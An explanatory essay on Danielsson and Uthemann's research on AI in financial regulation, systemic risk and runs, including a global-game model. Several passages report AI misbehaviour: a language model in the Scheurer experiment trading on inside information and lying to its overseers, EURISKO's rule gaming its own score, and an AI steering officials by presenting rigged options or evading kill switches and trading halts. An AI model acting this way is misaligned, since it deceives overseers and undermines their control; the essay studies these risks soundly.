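# Andreas Uthemann on artificial intelligence, financial regulation and systemic crises

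## Uthemann's work and the ideas it builds on

Andreas Uthemann is a financial economist at the Bank of Canada, Canada's central bank. He has written a series of papers on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects financial regulation and crises with Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (LSE). They expect AI to be good at supervising individual firms but a poor guide to crises that affect the whole financial system. They also expect banks' and investors' use of AI to make such crises faster and more severe unless central banks prepare for it.

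### Career and research on markets

Uthemann received his doctorate from University College London in 2015 and worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the LSE. He is now a Principal Researcher in the Financial Markets Department of the Bank of Canada. He is still a research associate of the LSE centre, though the economics research database RePEc, on its page *Andreas Uthemann*, lists his affiliation as 95% Bank of Canada and 5% LSE centre.

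Most of Uthemann's work is about market structure rather than AI. He studies who trades with whom, what each side knows, and how that knowledge gets into prices. One example is his research on derivatives that banks trade "over the counter", meaning that two parties agree a price in private and no exchange publishes it. A bank holding such a contract may be unsure what it is worth, and even less sure what rival banks think it is worth. To ease this problem, consensus pricing services collect price estimates from banks and send them the consensus in return.

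Ergun and Uthemann (2020), in *Strategic Uncertainty in Financial Markets*, measured how much this helps. An earlier version of the study, *Higher-order uncertainty in financial markets*, describes the data as banks' price estimates for options on the S&P 500 share index. They distinguished uncertainty about what an option is worth from uncertainty about competitors' valuations, which they call strategic uncertainty. They modelled each bank as a Bayesian learner, which uses the rules of probability to update its beliefs after each new consensus price, and estimated the model from the banks' submissions. They found that consensus prices reduced strategic uncertainty more than uncertainty about option values, especially in the most opaque parts of the market.

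The AI papers also use this distinction. An investor deciding whether to join a run (a rush to sell assets or withdraw funding before others do) has to judge how weak the system is and what other investors are about to do. Public information can align investors' expectations of each other even when it adds little to what they know about the system's weakness.

Two recent studies bear on crises more directly. *Central Bank Crisis Interventions and the Term Structure of Market Fear* (Bevilacqua, Danielsson and colleagues, including Uthemann, 2026) used option prices to measure how much investors feared a large fall in asset prices, over horizons from two weeks to ten years, and how those fears changed when the US Federal Reserve announced emergency measures in 2020. It found that asset purchases worked at short to medium horizons by reducing risk, while interest rate policy worked at longer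 horizons through the information it gave investors. The other study, which Uthemann wrote with two colleagues at the Bank of Canada, examined whether hedge funds made Government of Canada bonds harder to trade when war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026. It found no evidence that they did; the funds kept buying at auctions and mostly stuck to their usual strategies. The AI papers are largely theoretical and include no comparable test of whether a feared run actually took place.

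### The AI papers, in order

The series began before the current wave of AI. In *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk*, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017) asked which parts of financial control a machine could take over and how that would affect the stability of the system. Robert Macrae was a colleague at the LSE centre. The paper's example of a celebrated recent AI was AlphaGo Zero, a Google program that had taught itself the board game Go in three days.

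A reworked version, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, appeared on the working-paper site SSRN in June 2019, and the Journal of Banking and Finance published it under the same title in 2022. In it, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann ask how the whole financial system would be affected if regulators or banks used AI to control long-run and system-wide risks rather than day-to-day ones.

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann ask how AI could destabilise finance and how an authority should decide which of its tasks to give to AI. They propose six criteria for that decision. The paper first appeared in September 2023, and they revised it at least twice, in February and June 2024. In the February version they present a set of "conceptual challenges" that any regulator faces, human or machine, but by June they describe these as vulnerabilities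 of the financial system.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) addresses the fourth question, how AI affects the speed and severity of a crisis once one begins. The paper first circulated in July 2024 and appeared in the Journal of Financial Stability in 2025, after considerable revision. The early version had no formal model. In it, Danielsson and Uthemann listed economic weaknesses, such as missing data and the unpredictable responses of market participants, alongside the known hazards of AI, such as malicious use and misalignment, and argued that the two could make each other worse. They also discussed "kill switches" for shutting down an AI system in an emergency, and doubted that these would work safely.

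The July 2025 version is built around a game-theoretic model that Danielsson and Uthemann adapted from Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's work on currency attacks. An appendix derives the model's main result. This version no longer includes the kill switches. The authors thank an editor and two anonymous referees, so the model may well have been added during journal review.

The 2017 paper already ends with the prediction "Lower volatility and fatter tails" (calmer ordinary days and more extreme bad ones), and the 2025 paper concludes much the same. Because the model came eight years after the prediction, it is not separate evidence that the prediction is right, but it can usefully show that the argument is internally consistent and what assumptions it depends on.

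In their May 2025 policy brief, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann explain what central banks should do now to contain the risks from AI and to use it in their own work.

Uthemann wrote all of these AI papers with co-authors, and the papers don't identify who contributed which ideas. Those written since Uthemann joined the Bank of Canada carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent the Bank's views.

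### Concepts from financial economics

Microprudential regulation applies rules and supervision to individual firms, such as checks on a bank's risk management, compliance and treatment of customers. It resembles a roadworthiness test, in which a mechanic checks one car's brakes and lights against a fixed list. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole financial system stable, including by preventing and resolving crises. This is more like keeping a motorway free of pile-ups, which can happen even when every car has passed its test, because they come from how drivers react to one another in fog.

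Danielsson and colleagues describe the difference between microprudential and macroprudential supervision in terms of optimisation. A microprudential supervisor can solve a sequence of small problems, one institution or one position at a time, and the solutions together are acceptable. The macroprudential problem can't be divided this way, and controlling risk separately in each part of each bank can even increase the danger, because the worst risks tend to emerge where apparently unconnected parts of the system meet.

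This builds on a distinction that Danielsson and Shin introduced in 2002 between exogenous and endogenous risk. Exogenous risk comes from outside the market. The 2017 paper gives the example of a lottery with odds of one in a million, where a player can know the odds and buying a ticket does not change them. Endogenous risk comes from market participants reacting to one another. For example, a rumour of a petrol shortage can cause one, because drivers who expect the pumps to run dry rush to fill their tanks. No one could have predicted that shortage from sales figures for ordinary weeks.

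Almost all financial risk is endogenous to some degree, as the three authors say. Treating it as exogenous is an approximation, though often a harmless one. A single trading desk is too small to change the market, so past prices are a fair guide to what it might lose tomorrow. The approximation is worse for a whole bank, and worse still for the financial system. This is the main reason the authors trust AI with routine supervision but not with crises.

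The petrol rumour also involves strategic complementarity, meaning that one participant's action makes the same action more attractive to others. At a seated concert, once the front row stands up, each row behind has to stand to see the stage, even if everyone would rather sit. Selling into a falling market can work the same way, since each sale pushes the price down and gives the remaining holders more reason to sell before it falls further. Danielsson and Uthemann think that many, perhaps most, decisions in financial markets are complementary, in booms as well as in panics. Disagreement limits the effect, because when investors interpret a shock differently, some buy while others sell, and together they absorb it.

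The crises paper also assumes that banks maximise profits subject to not going bankrupt, a criterion Danielsson and Uthemann borrow from A. D. Roy (1952). On a normal day the bankruptcy condition hardly matters, and the bank looks for profit. When failure becomes a real possibility, avoiding it is nearly all that matters, so the bank hoards cash, sells risky assets and keeps only the safest ones, such as deposits at the central bank. Similarly, a family that was comparing investment funds might put everything into a savings account when its main earner hears of layoffs at work.

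The bank's aim changes abruptly, although the rule behind it stays the same. Unlike a careful family, which does its neighbours no harm, a bank that hoards cash withdraws funding from other banks. Those banks then have reason to hoard as well, which is how one bank's change of aim becomes a run.

### AI as a "rational maximising agent"

AI has no standard definition, and in the regulation paper Danielsson and Uthemann consider several, including one from ChatGPT. They settle on a computer algorithm that performs tasks a human would otherwise do. They also draw on Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell's textbook for the idea of a rational maximising agent, which is a program with an objective and some model of its surroundings that chooses the action expected to serve the objective best. They contrast this with statistics and machine learning, which they say provide numbers to a person who then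 decides. They use "AI" for systems that also make recommendations and decisions.

The approach appeals to economists because economic theory already describes people and firms as maximisers. In a standard model of a run, an investor compares the payoffs from selling and holding on, given their beliefs about the market and everyone else. The mathematics doesn't require the investor to be human, so Danielsson and Uthemann can put an algorithm in the investor's place, keep the existing theory, and ask what changes when some players have more precise information, share more of it and act faster.

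The theory of incentives also applies to banks' use of AI. Economists treat regulation as a principal-agent problem, in which the regulator (the principal) wants the bank (the agent) to act in society's interest but cannot see everything the bank does. A bank that relies on AI has the same difficulty with its own program, which creates a second principal-agent problem inside the first. The usual remedies, such as fines and lost bonuses, are poorly suited to this second problem because they can influence a manager but not a program that optimizes only the objective its designers gave it.

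Usefully, the definition does not depend on how clever the machines are. In June 2024 the authors wrote that the AI of the day matched patterns without understanding them as humans do. Such judgements date quickly, but a program can match patterns and still maximise, so the economic argument holds whether or not that judgement remains true.

But a maximiser with a fixed objective is an idealisation, and language models may fit it poorly. Danielsson and Uthemann's favourite illustration is an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, in which a language model was instructed to maximise profits and to comply with securities law. When it received private information, it traded on it illegally, then lied about this to its human overseers. Danielsson and Uthemann take this as a case of an agent finding a harmful path to its goal. But the model broke one of its two instructions, which is also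 what one would expect from a system that weighs its instructions inconsistently. Standard theory explains much less about such a system.

### The view that AI is nothing new

Danielsson and Uthemann argue in the policy brief that AI differs from earlier technologies because it makes decisions itself, whereas they informed human decision-makers. Danielsson makes the same argument in *AI and stability*, in reply to commentators, whom he does not name, who see AI as one more in a long line of technologies that have reshaped financial services without fundamentally altering the system. They think central banks can carry on as usual and leave AI to their IT or data departments.

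This reply is not enough on its own, because computers have been making trading decisions for decades. When the website Naked Capitalism republished Danielsson and Uthemann's column *AI Financial Crises* (2024), its editor added that such a crisis had already happened in the stock market crash of 1987, which the editor blamed on portfolio insurance, a form of automated selling. It is debatable whether portfolio insurance counts as AI, but the ability to act without a human does not by itself distinguish the new technology from the old.

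Danielsson and Uthemann give a better answer in the 2025 version of the crises paper. They note that high-frequency trading programs typically pursue narrow aims in a single security or a closely related pair, and that trading halts have effectively contained the volatility these programs cause. An AI system can pursue its aims across many markets and learn from how other traders respond. It might even anticipate the halt and work around it. The difference is plausible, though one of degree, and the paper gives arguments for it but no measurements.

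The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. The policy brief grants that AI "does not appear to pose fundamental threats to financial stability" and acts through existing weaknesses. The crises paper traces those weaknesses (too much borrowing, the scramble for cash under stress, and opacity) back to the crisis of 1763. A sceptic could accept all of that. The remaining practical disagreement is whether AI makes markets so much faster and more uniform that central banks' current crisis tools would fail.

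In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a note based on a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) take a view closer to that of Danielsson and Uthemann. They identify five features of AI that could amplify risks in the financial system, including speed and the uniformity of models, and recommend adjusting regulation and supervision in response. Their support is not entirely independent, since Robin Lumsdaine was a discussant of the 2023 regulation paper and the report cites the 2022 paper with Macrae.

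## The argument from past crises: why AI suits routine supervision better than crises

A program that learns from examples needs many that resemble the case it is applied to. Routine supervision provides them, because banks make millions of similar loans and payments and the rules change slowly. A mistaken fraud alert also does little harm and is soon noticed. Systemic crises provide few examples, and they differ from one another. Danielsson and Uthemann base most of their argument on this difference between routine supervision and crises.

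### Rare events that differ in detail

The typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, a figure that Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann take from an International Monetary Fund database. Financial firms record every trade, but nearly all of those records describe ordinary days. Firms also code the same transaction in different ways, and the law often stops one authority from sharing its data with another. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the coding problem to fade, partly because of AI, but they expect the legal barriers to last.

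Crises share a few underlying causes, such as heavy borrowing, but which data matter depends on the details of each crisis. In their 2019 draft, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann trace how the 2008 crisis developed. Lenders made subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) under the rules of individual US states. Investment banks in New York bought the loans, a New York insurer guaranteed them through a London subsidiary, and municipalities across Europe ended up holding the resulting securities. Each step left a record somewhere, but no authority could see the whole market for structured credit (securities built from pools of loans), and none knew that it needed to. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann argue that an AI trained on all the financial data from 1990 to 2007 would have learned nothing about the coming crisis.

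The sums involved would not have helped anyone foresee the 2008 crisis either. When US shares fell 23% in one day in October 1987, investors lost about $600 billion, with little effect on the wider economy. The whole subprime market was worth less than $1.2 trillion. If half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half of what those borrowers owed, the loss would have been under $300 billion, and Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann note that actual losses were much smaller. The mortgage losses did more damage than the 1987 crash because they exposed links between banks that nobody had prepared for. Danielsson and his co-authors call such events unknown unknowns, as opposed to known unknowns like a fall in share prices, which everyone knows can happen.

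Past crises are also subject to a selection effect. Authorities repair the weaknesses they can see, so the crises that still happen tend to start where they were not looking. In the conference slides *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) adds that nobody knows about the crises that supervisors prevented. A program trained on the historical record therefore has data on the failures of supervision but on few of its successes.

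But the claim that an AI would have learned nothing is too strong. *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, examined postwar crises around the world and found that after three years of rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, a country had a 40% chance of entering a crisis within the next three years, compared with about 7% in normal times. Danielsson's own research also weakens the claim. His 2022 paper with Uthemann cites earlier work he did with two colleagues as evidence that calm markets encourage the risk-taking that later causes trouble.

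An AI could learn a pattern like that and warn that a country was in danger, but it could not tell from the pattern which market would fail or which banks would pass on the losses. Most of its warnings would also be false alarms, since 60% of these booms do not lead to a crisis within three years, and a supervisor who restrained lending after every warning would reduce growth. So the uniqueness of crises is a better argument against letting AI manage a crisis than against using it for early warning.

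### Behaviour that changes under control

Even a complete record could mislead, because people change their behaviour when an authority acts on what it has learned. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1974 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Suppose a program finds that banks with plenty of government bonds rarely fail. If regulators then reward banks for holding these bonds, weak banks will buy them too, and the bonds will no longer indicate strength.

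Robert Lucas gave the general explanation in 1976. People base their choices on the rules they face, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do under a new rule. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Governments tried to exploit it by accepting more inflation in return for more jobs. Workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices, so the inflation remained but the extra jobs did not.

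An AI supervisor may therefore have no data on the choice it has to make. To judge an action *a* in circumstances *x*, it needs to know the likely outcome *y*. If no authority has ever taken action *a* in circumstances like *x*, the data contain no such outcome, and better statistical methods can't extract one.

Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that the problem has limits. They draw on Christopher Sims, who argued in 1980 that a purely statistical model can still guide policy if its data include past policy changes. Central banks have changed interest rates many times, so Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to do much better than older statistical models on questions about interest rates. AI has far less to learn from when an authority does something new, as Sweden did in 1992 when it split failing banks into good and bad parts.

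The outcome of a crisis also depends on people whose reactions nobody has observed. In the policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann point out that nobody can predict how future politicians, bank chief executives and central bank governors will act. They may even change the law, as Switzerland did through emergency legislation when Credit Suisse failed in 2023.

### Gaming a predictable supervisor

The Lucas critique applies even when nobody means any harm, but banks also study the rules to get around them. Danielsson and Uthemann call this optimisation against the system. Their policy brief gives the example of the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's assets and other exposures relative to its capital. A bank that borrows $100 million to buy shares adds the full amount to its exposures. It might instead sign a derivatives contract that gives it the same gains and losses but counts for much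 less under the rule. The bank then takes the same risk but reports a safer ratio. Banks did this long before AI, but a program can search through far more combinations of contracts than a team of lawyers.

Technology companies face similar adversaries, such as spammers trying to get past a filter. They keep the filter secret, change it constantly and vary its responses at random. A financial supervisor can do little of this, because its rules have to be public, stable and the same for every firm. An AI supervisor couldn't randomly give two banks different answers to identical applications. This restriction also makes it hard for the AI to learn, because learning requires experiments. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann think the law alone would prevent a machine from experimenting on the financial system.

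The three authors accept that human supervisors also have to be fair and predictable. But people take days to answer and differ somewhat in their judgement, so working out exactly what they will allow is slow and expensive. If an AI supervisor answers in seconds, a bank can submit thousands of slightly different cases and find out exactly what the supervisor will allow. The 2022 paper compares this to the way human drivers can take advantage of a self-driving car once they have learned how it reacts.

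A supervisor has a fairly simple defence against the mapping: answering more slowly. It can limit the number of questions, charge for them or investigate a bank that asks too many. Slower answers would give up some of the efficiency that made AI attractive, but that would probably be acceptable in routine supervision.

The difficulty is greater in a crisis. Central banks often keep their intentions vague so that investors do not take risks in expectation of a rescue, and an AI with fixed objectives can't do the same. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann worry that such an AI would create visible trigger points around which traders could coordinate. This concern is in tension with Danielsson and Uthemann's later proposal for central bank lending that starts automatically at a preset trigger.

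Some users of AI want to do damage rather than make a profit. Danielsson and Uthemann mention criminals demanding a ransom, terrorists and hostile states, though they expect the most common misuse to come from bank employees who stay just within the law. Their policy brief describes a "defender's dilemma", in which the authorities have to watch the entire system because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. A patient attacker can also wait until markets are already under stress and strike at the weakest point. Each authority sees only its own part of the system, so some of the best places to hide are at the boundaries between authorities.

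Danielsson and Uthemann suspect that better AI will widen the attacker's advantage, but they do not measure this. Defenders have advantages too. A supervisor can demand confidential records that an attacker can't see and close a loophole for everyone with one rule change. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves suggest using AI to simulate misbehaviour and strengthen the rulebook in advance. The dilemma is more convincing for attacks during a crisis, when there is no time to rewrite rules.

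### Trust earned on easy tasks

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that an authority could keep using AI only where it works well, because success on easy tasks creates pressure to give it harder ones.

The 2019 draft uses a small formula to explain why this is dangerous. A regulator tells the machine to choose the action *x* that makes *f(x)* as small as possible, where *f* might be the expected losses of banks. But the regulator's true aim is to minimise

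*U(x, z) = f(x) + z*

where *z* is another harm, which the regulator either overlooked or found too complicated to write down. It might be the damage to businesses that can no longer borrow. The machine may then reduce *f(x)* by a method that makes *z* as large as possible, such as stopping banks from lending. In calm times *z* may hardly vary with the machine's choices, so minimising *f(x)* gives nearly the same result as minimising *U*, and the machine performs very well. Its record in those years says little about what it will do when *z* starts to matter.

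The authors illustrate this with EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University entered in the 1981 US championship of a science-fiction war game called Traveller. They say it won by sinking its own slowest ships so the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre, a tactic that a human admiral would know is unacceptable.

EURISKO won two victories, not the three that Uthemann's papers count. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the 1981 fleet won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, against opponents who typically had about 20. EURISKO had developed this design through some 10,000 simulated battles. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982, when it sank its own ships. They then asked Lenat not to come back. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win because he had weeded out bad ideas, so EURISKO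 was less independent than the papers suggest.

Another episode in Johnson's article fits the formula better. EURISKO scored each of its rules of thumb by how valuable it was, and Lenat noticed one whose score kept rising. The rule looked for the most valuable new ideas in the system and entered its own name as their creator, but did nothing useful itself. In the formula, the score was *f(x)*, and the missing term was whether the rule had contributed anything.

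In finance, "wrong-way risk" means that a risky activity grows as it becomes more dangerous. Danielsson and Uthemann apply the term to AI because the authorities may rely on it most for the decisions on which it has the least information. They compare this to the Peter principle, the half-serious rule that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. They also note that people were once wary of computers that land aircraft but now accept them. That comparison understates the problem, because engineers can rehearse a landing in bad weather thousands of times and the weather does not react to the autopilot, while nobody can rehearse the next financial crisis in the same way.

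Danielsson and Uthemann do not believe the common claim that AI will only advise and a person will always decide. Private firms that remove the person will act faster and at lower cost, and the rest will have to follow. Inside an authority, the AI can shape the decision through the options it presents. They imagine an AI that offers one sensible option and one disastrous one, so that the official has no real choice. Danielsson adds that automation can remove the junior jobs in which future overseers would have learned the work. After some years, the authority may no longer understand its own system well enough to overrule the AI, or be able to switch it off safely.

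The argument about competition is weaker for a central bank, which has no rival to undercut it. Danielsson and Uthemann admit that human advisers also present their options selectively, and leaders deal with this by consulting several. An authority could do the same with AI. They recommend taking advice from several vendors on important questions, mainly to keep everyone from sharing the same blind spots. Disagreement between systems would also show an official that there were other options. The loss of human expertise is harder to guard against because it happens slowly and saves money every year.

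### The six criteria

Danielsson and Uthemann apply their six criteria for using AI to seven groups of tasks, which range from fraud detection to a global crisis.

| Criterion | Question | Fraud detection | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Very rare or missing |
| Mutability | Do the rules change in response to events? | Very little | Completely |
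| Objectives | Can the authority state clearly what it wants? | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority | Who can take the decision? | One body | Several bodies in several countries |
| Responsibility | Is it clear who answers for mistakes? | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | How bad is a mistake? | Small | Very severe |

When a bank's program blocks an honest customer's card, the customer complains, the bank unblocks it and the program has one more example to learn from. In a global crisis, governments may have to decide within a weekend whether taxpayers or a bank's creditors will bear a loss, and may change the law to carry out that decision. They can't try again, and people may still disagree decades later about whether they chose correctly.

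Fraud detection is a useful test of the argument about changing behaviour, because fraudsters adapt too. They learn what triggers an alert and try something else. AI still works well there because new cases arrive every day and the program can keep up. Goodhart's law is therefore not enough to rule out AI. AI has trouble when behaviour changes and relevant events are also decades apart.

The criteria are almost entirely about the task rather than how capable the AI is, so they have not become outdated as the technology has improved. But they have no weights or passing mark, which matters for tasks that fall between routine supervision and crises. For the failure of a small bank, the authors rate the data as limited, the rules as partly changeable, the objectives as clear and the consequences as moderate. An authority could reasonably conclude from these ratings either that AI suits the task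 or that it does not.

### Would human supervisors do better?

Human supervisors did not foresee the 2008 crisis either. They also lack data on events that have never happened, and firms have been getting around their rules for centuries. The 2019 draft gives examples of people leaving out an important *z*. During the Great Depression, the US Federal Reserve worried about inflation and encouraging recklessness while prices fell and banks failed. Before 2007, central banks concentrated on monetary policy and neglected financial stability.

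Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann reply that people can recognise what they have missed and change their aims. In 1914 the approach of war set off an unprecedented financial crisis, and officials drew on their experience in other fields to contain it. Crisis decisions also bring together ministers, central bankers, lawyers and bankers, who each know things that are not written down and who argue about what matters. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann say that nobody knows how to reproduce that process in a machine.

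This reply relies on the crises in which people corrected their aims in time. The Federal Reserve of the early 1930s also had committees and experienced people, but they did not do so. By May 2025 Danielsson and Uthemann were making a more modest claim, that AI has no "intrinsic advantage" over human supervisors in preventing crises. That is easier to defend, since both lack the same data.

### Which claims have aged

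Parts of the original argument depended on the limits of AI at the time. In 2019 Uthemann and his co-authors said that learning programs came nowhere near human performance at poker, where players can't see each other's cards. This was already out of date for the two-player game, since a program called Libratus had beaten leading professionals in 2017. Their 2022 paper acknowledges AI's success at poker with several players and uses Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation, as a harder case. Later that year Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy at the level of strong human players. The argument's better point was that financial markets, unlike any of these games, have rules and players that keep changing.

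The 2019 draft also said that one could not ask an AI how it would handle a hypothetical situation and why. Language models now answer such questions in detail, but as of 2026 it is still uncertain whether the reasons they give are the ones that produced their decisions. Danielsson describes after-the-fact explanations as partial and often misleading, and calls explainability "limited but improving". A bank that wants to challenge a penalty in court needs more than a fluent explanation that might be false.

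Danielsson and Uthemann's 2024 remark that AI "merely matches patterns" has held up worst. In his December 2025 slides, Danielsson still says that AI is not good at intuition, by which he means finding a helpful analogy in an unrelated field. He also reports there that a Google AI took two days on a problem about drug-resistant bacteria that Imperial College researchers had studied for years. It produced five hypotheses, all valid and one new. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades.

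A related claim in the 2022 paper has also weakened. It was that an AI would need to work with economic models that spell out causes to get past the Lucas critique, and that this would be difficult. Danielsson notes in his slides that the Bank of Canada estimated that US tariffs of 25% would reduce Canadian output by 6%, while the Chinese language model DeepSeek built its own model in 12 seconds and estimated 4%, with a range of 1% to 8%. The example does not show which estimate was better, but it shows that AI can now reason from economic theory about a policy with little precedent.

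In 2022 the three authors suspected that the problems would remain "regardless of the trajectory of technology". This still looks right for some of the problems. A more capable AI can make better guesses about how a future finance minister or bank chief executive will behave under extreme pressure, but it can't check those guesses until a crisis comes. It also can't settle whose losses matter most, which is a political choice that governments tend to put off until a crisis forces it. And however capable its software becomes, a supervisor will still owe the firms it oversees public rules and consistent treatment, and those firms will use equally capable software to look for gaps in the rules.

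## The formal model: how AI changes a run, and the policies drawn from it

Danielsson and Uthemann study what investors do when a crisis threatens, which matters a great deal if neither people nor AI can reliably foresee one. They use a global game, a model in which many players with slightly different information each decide whether to take an action that benefits them only if enough others take it too. Here the players are human and AI investors deciding whether to join a run.

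### The basic game

Danielsson and Uthemann measure the strength of the financial system by θ (theta), the share of investors who would have to run to cause a crisis. If θ is 0.4, the system withstands a run by 39% of investors but not by 40%. Each investor faces these payoffs:

| | Crisis (share running reaches θ) | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −c | b − c |

An investor who stays pays a cost *c*, such as the interest on money borrowed to hold an asset, and receives a larger amount *b* if the system survives. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the investor gains 1 if there is no crisis and loses 1 if there is one.

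If everyone knew that θ was 0.4, the model could not predict whether investors would stay or run, because each would do best by doing what they expected the others to do. The global game removes this ambiguity by giving each investor a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Investors run if their estimate is below some cut-off.

The solution comes from the marginal investor, whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. This investor can't tell whether other investors' estimates are mostly higher or mostly lower, so any share of them running, from none to all, seems equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is therefore θ itself. At the crisis threshold, θ\*, the marginal investor expects to gain nothing by staying:

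*θ\* × b − c = 0, so θ\* = c/b*

With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the threshold θ\* is 0.5. A run succeeds against any system weaker than this, including many that would have survived if investors had not run. A higher θ\* therefore means a more fragile system.

### Sharper information: calmer days and more complete runs

The first of AI's three effects in the model is to make private estimates more accurate. This changes how many investors run on either side of the threshold θ\*, but not θ\* itself, because its formula does not include the accuracy of the estimates.

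Suppose the threshold stays at 0.5 and estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the system's true strength is 0.55, a quarter of investors receive an estimate below 0.5 and run, but no crisis follows. If its strength is 0.45, three-quarters run and the system fails. If AI reduces the largest error to 0.01, nobody runs in the first case and everybody runs in the second.

This is the model's best support for the claim that AI calms small shocks and worsens large ones. Danielsson and Uthemann also argue for the claim without the model. When a shock looks manageable, AI investors hold on or buy what others are selling in panic, which limits how far prices fall. Buying makes sense because prices often recover quickly after a crisis. When a shock threatens the AI investors' survival, each tries to sell before the others. In their policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann worry that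 central banks will see only the calming effect and conclude that AI makes markets safer.

The model supports only part of this. It has no prices, so it can't show that they become less volatile, and investors who stay merely keep what they have. A crisis is worse only in that more investors run. Sharper private information doesn't make crises more frequent, so a claim that AI makes them more likely has to rest on one of the other two effects.

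### Shared information and herding

The second effect comes from information that all investors share. If a public signal is accurate enough compared with private estimates, "everyone runs" and "everyone stays" can again both be equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by acting differently. This is because every investor has seen the signal and knows that the others have too.

A rumour might then determine which of them occurs. Danielsson's (2026) lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a man in uniform who arrived in Dover in 1814 with false news of Napoleon's death. The London market rallied before people discovered the hoax. A convincing fake video about a failing bank could now start a run before anyone had time to check it.

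Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes multiple equilibria more likely because programs with similar designs and training data give more weight to the information they share. But they assume this rather than derive it. More precise private estimates, which AI is also supposed to provide, make a single equilibrium more likely. Danielsson and Uthemann do not show which effect is larger.

In practice, this argument concerns risk monoculture, where many institutions measure and manage risk in the same way and so react alike. Firms copy the most successful designs, buy data from the same few vendors and train their programs to pursue profit. A pension fund and a hedge fund have different aims, but if they rely on the same view of risk, they may sell on the same day. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann add that even programs from different vendors could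 change their decisions together if the vendors retrain them at about the same time.

Monoculture also strengthens procyclicality, the tendency of banks' behaviour to amplify booms and busts. In a boom, recent prices are stable, so a program trained on them estimates that risk is low and the bank lends more, which prolongs the boom. After a crash, the same program estimates that risk is high and the bank cuts lending just when borrowers need it. One bank doing this has little effect, but if most banks do it at once, few buyers remain and prices fall further than the news justifies.

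Better risk management can make this worse. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann pointed out in 2019 that as firms improve their estimates, they converge towards the same best answer. Danielsson adds in his 2026 slides that programs can coordinate without communicating. When one withdraws money, prices move, and the others treat the price change as new information and withdraw too.

However, similar software does not have to produce similar trades, because firms give their programs different instructions and hold different assets. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran tests with AI investors and found that the type of AI may matter too.

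### Speed and the crisis threshold

The third effect is the only one that moves θ\*. Suppose a share μ (mu) of investors are AI and always get out when they try to run, while a human who tries succeeds only with probability *p*. The threshold becomes:

*θ\* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]*

The term in square brackets is the amount investors would actually withdraw if everyone tried to run. All the AI investors would get out, but only a fraction *p* of the humans would. A human who fails to get out receives the same payoff as one who stayed, so humans lose nothing by trying and use the same cut-off as AI.

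*M* denotes the term in brackets. The marginal investor now considers every level of withdrawals between zero and *M* equally likely. The chance that withdrawals stay below θ\* is therefore θ\*/*M*, and staying breaks even when *b* × θ\*/*M* = *c*, which rearranges to the formula. In their appendix, Danielsson and Uthemann take this last step from a 2012 model by Sakovics and Steiner instead of deriving it.

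The following numbers are illustrative, with *c/b* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6:

| AI share of investors (μ) | Withdrawals if everyone tries to run (M) | Crisis threshold (θ\*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A system with a strength of 0.35 would survive if all investors were human but fail if half were AI, because the investors would be more likely to get their money out. The system itself would be the same, and the investors would be no more fearful.

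This result comes from AI's ability to get out reliably, not from its intelligence. A market of humans who could always get out would have the same threshold as a market made up entirely of AI, and a good banking app could have the same effect. If humans already succeed 95% of the time, replacing all of them with AI raises the threshold only from 0.475 to 0.50. Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate *p*, the AI share or the ratio *c/b* for any real market, so the model gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The effect may be small for bank deposits, because customers can already move them quickly online. Cecchetti and colleagues note that regulators are already reconsidering liquidity rules for this reason.

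### Can a crisis unfold in minutes?

Danielsson and Uthemann's best-known prediction is that crises which once took days or weeks will take minutes or hours. The model can't produce this prediction because it doesn't represent the passage of time. Investors all decide once, and those who run get a payoff of zero whether they leave first or last.

The prediction comes from a separate argument about the advantage of leaving first. Danielsson cites Archegos, an investment fund that collapsed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. Danielsson says that banks' treasury departments, which manage cash and funding, are already among the heaviest users of AI in banking. In an article on AI and stability, he suggests that a bank's AI might act before its chief executive could answer a call from the central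 bank governor.

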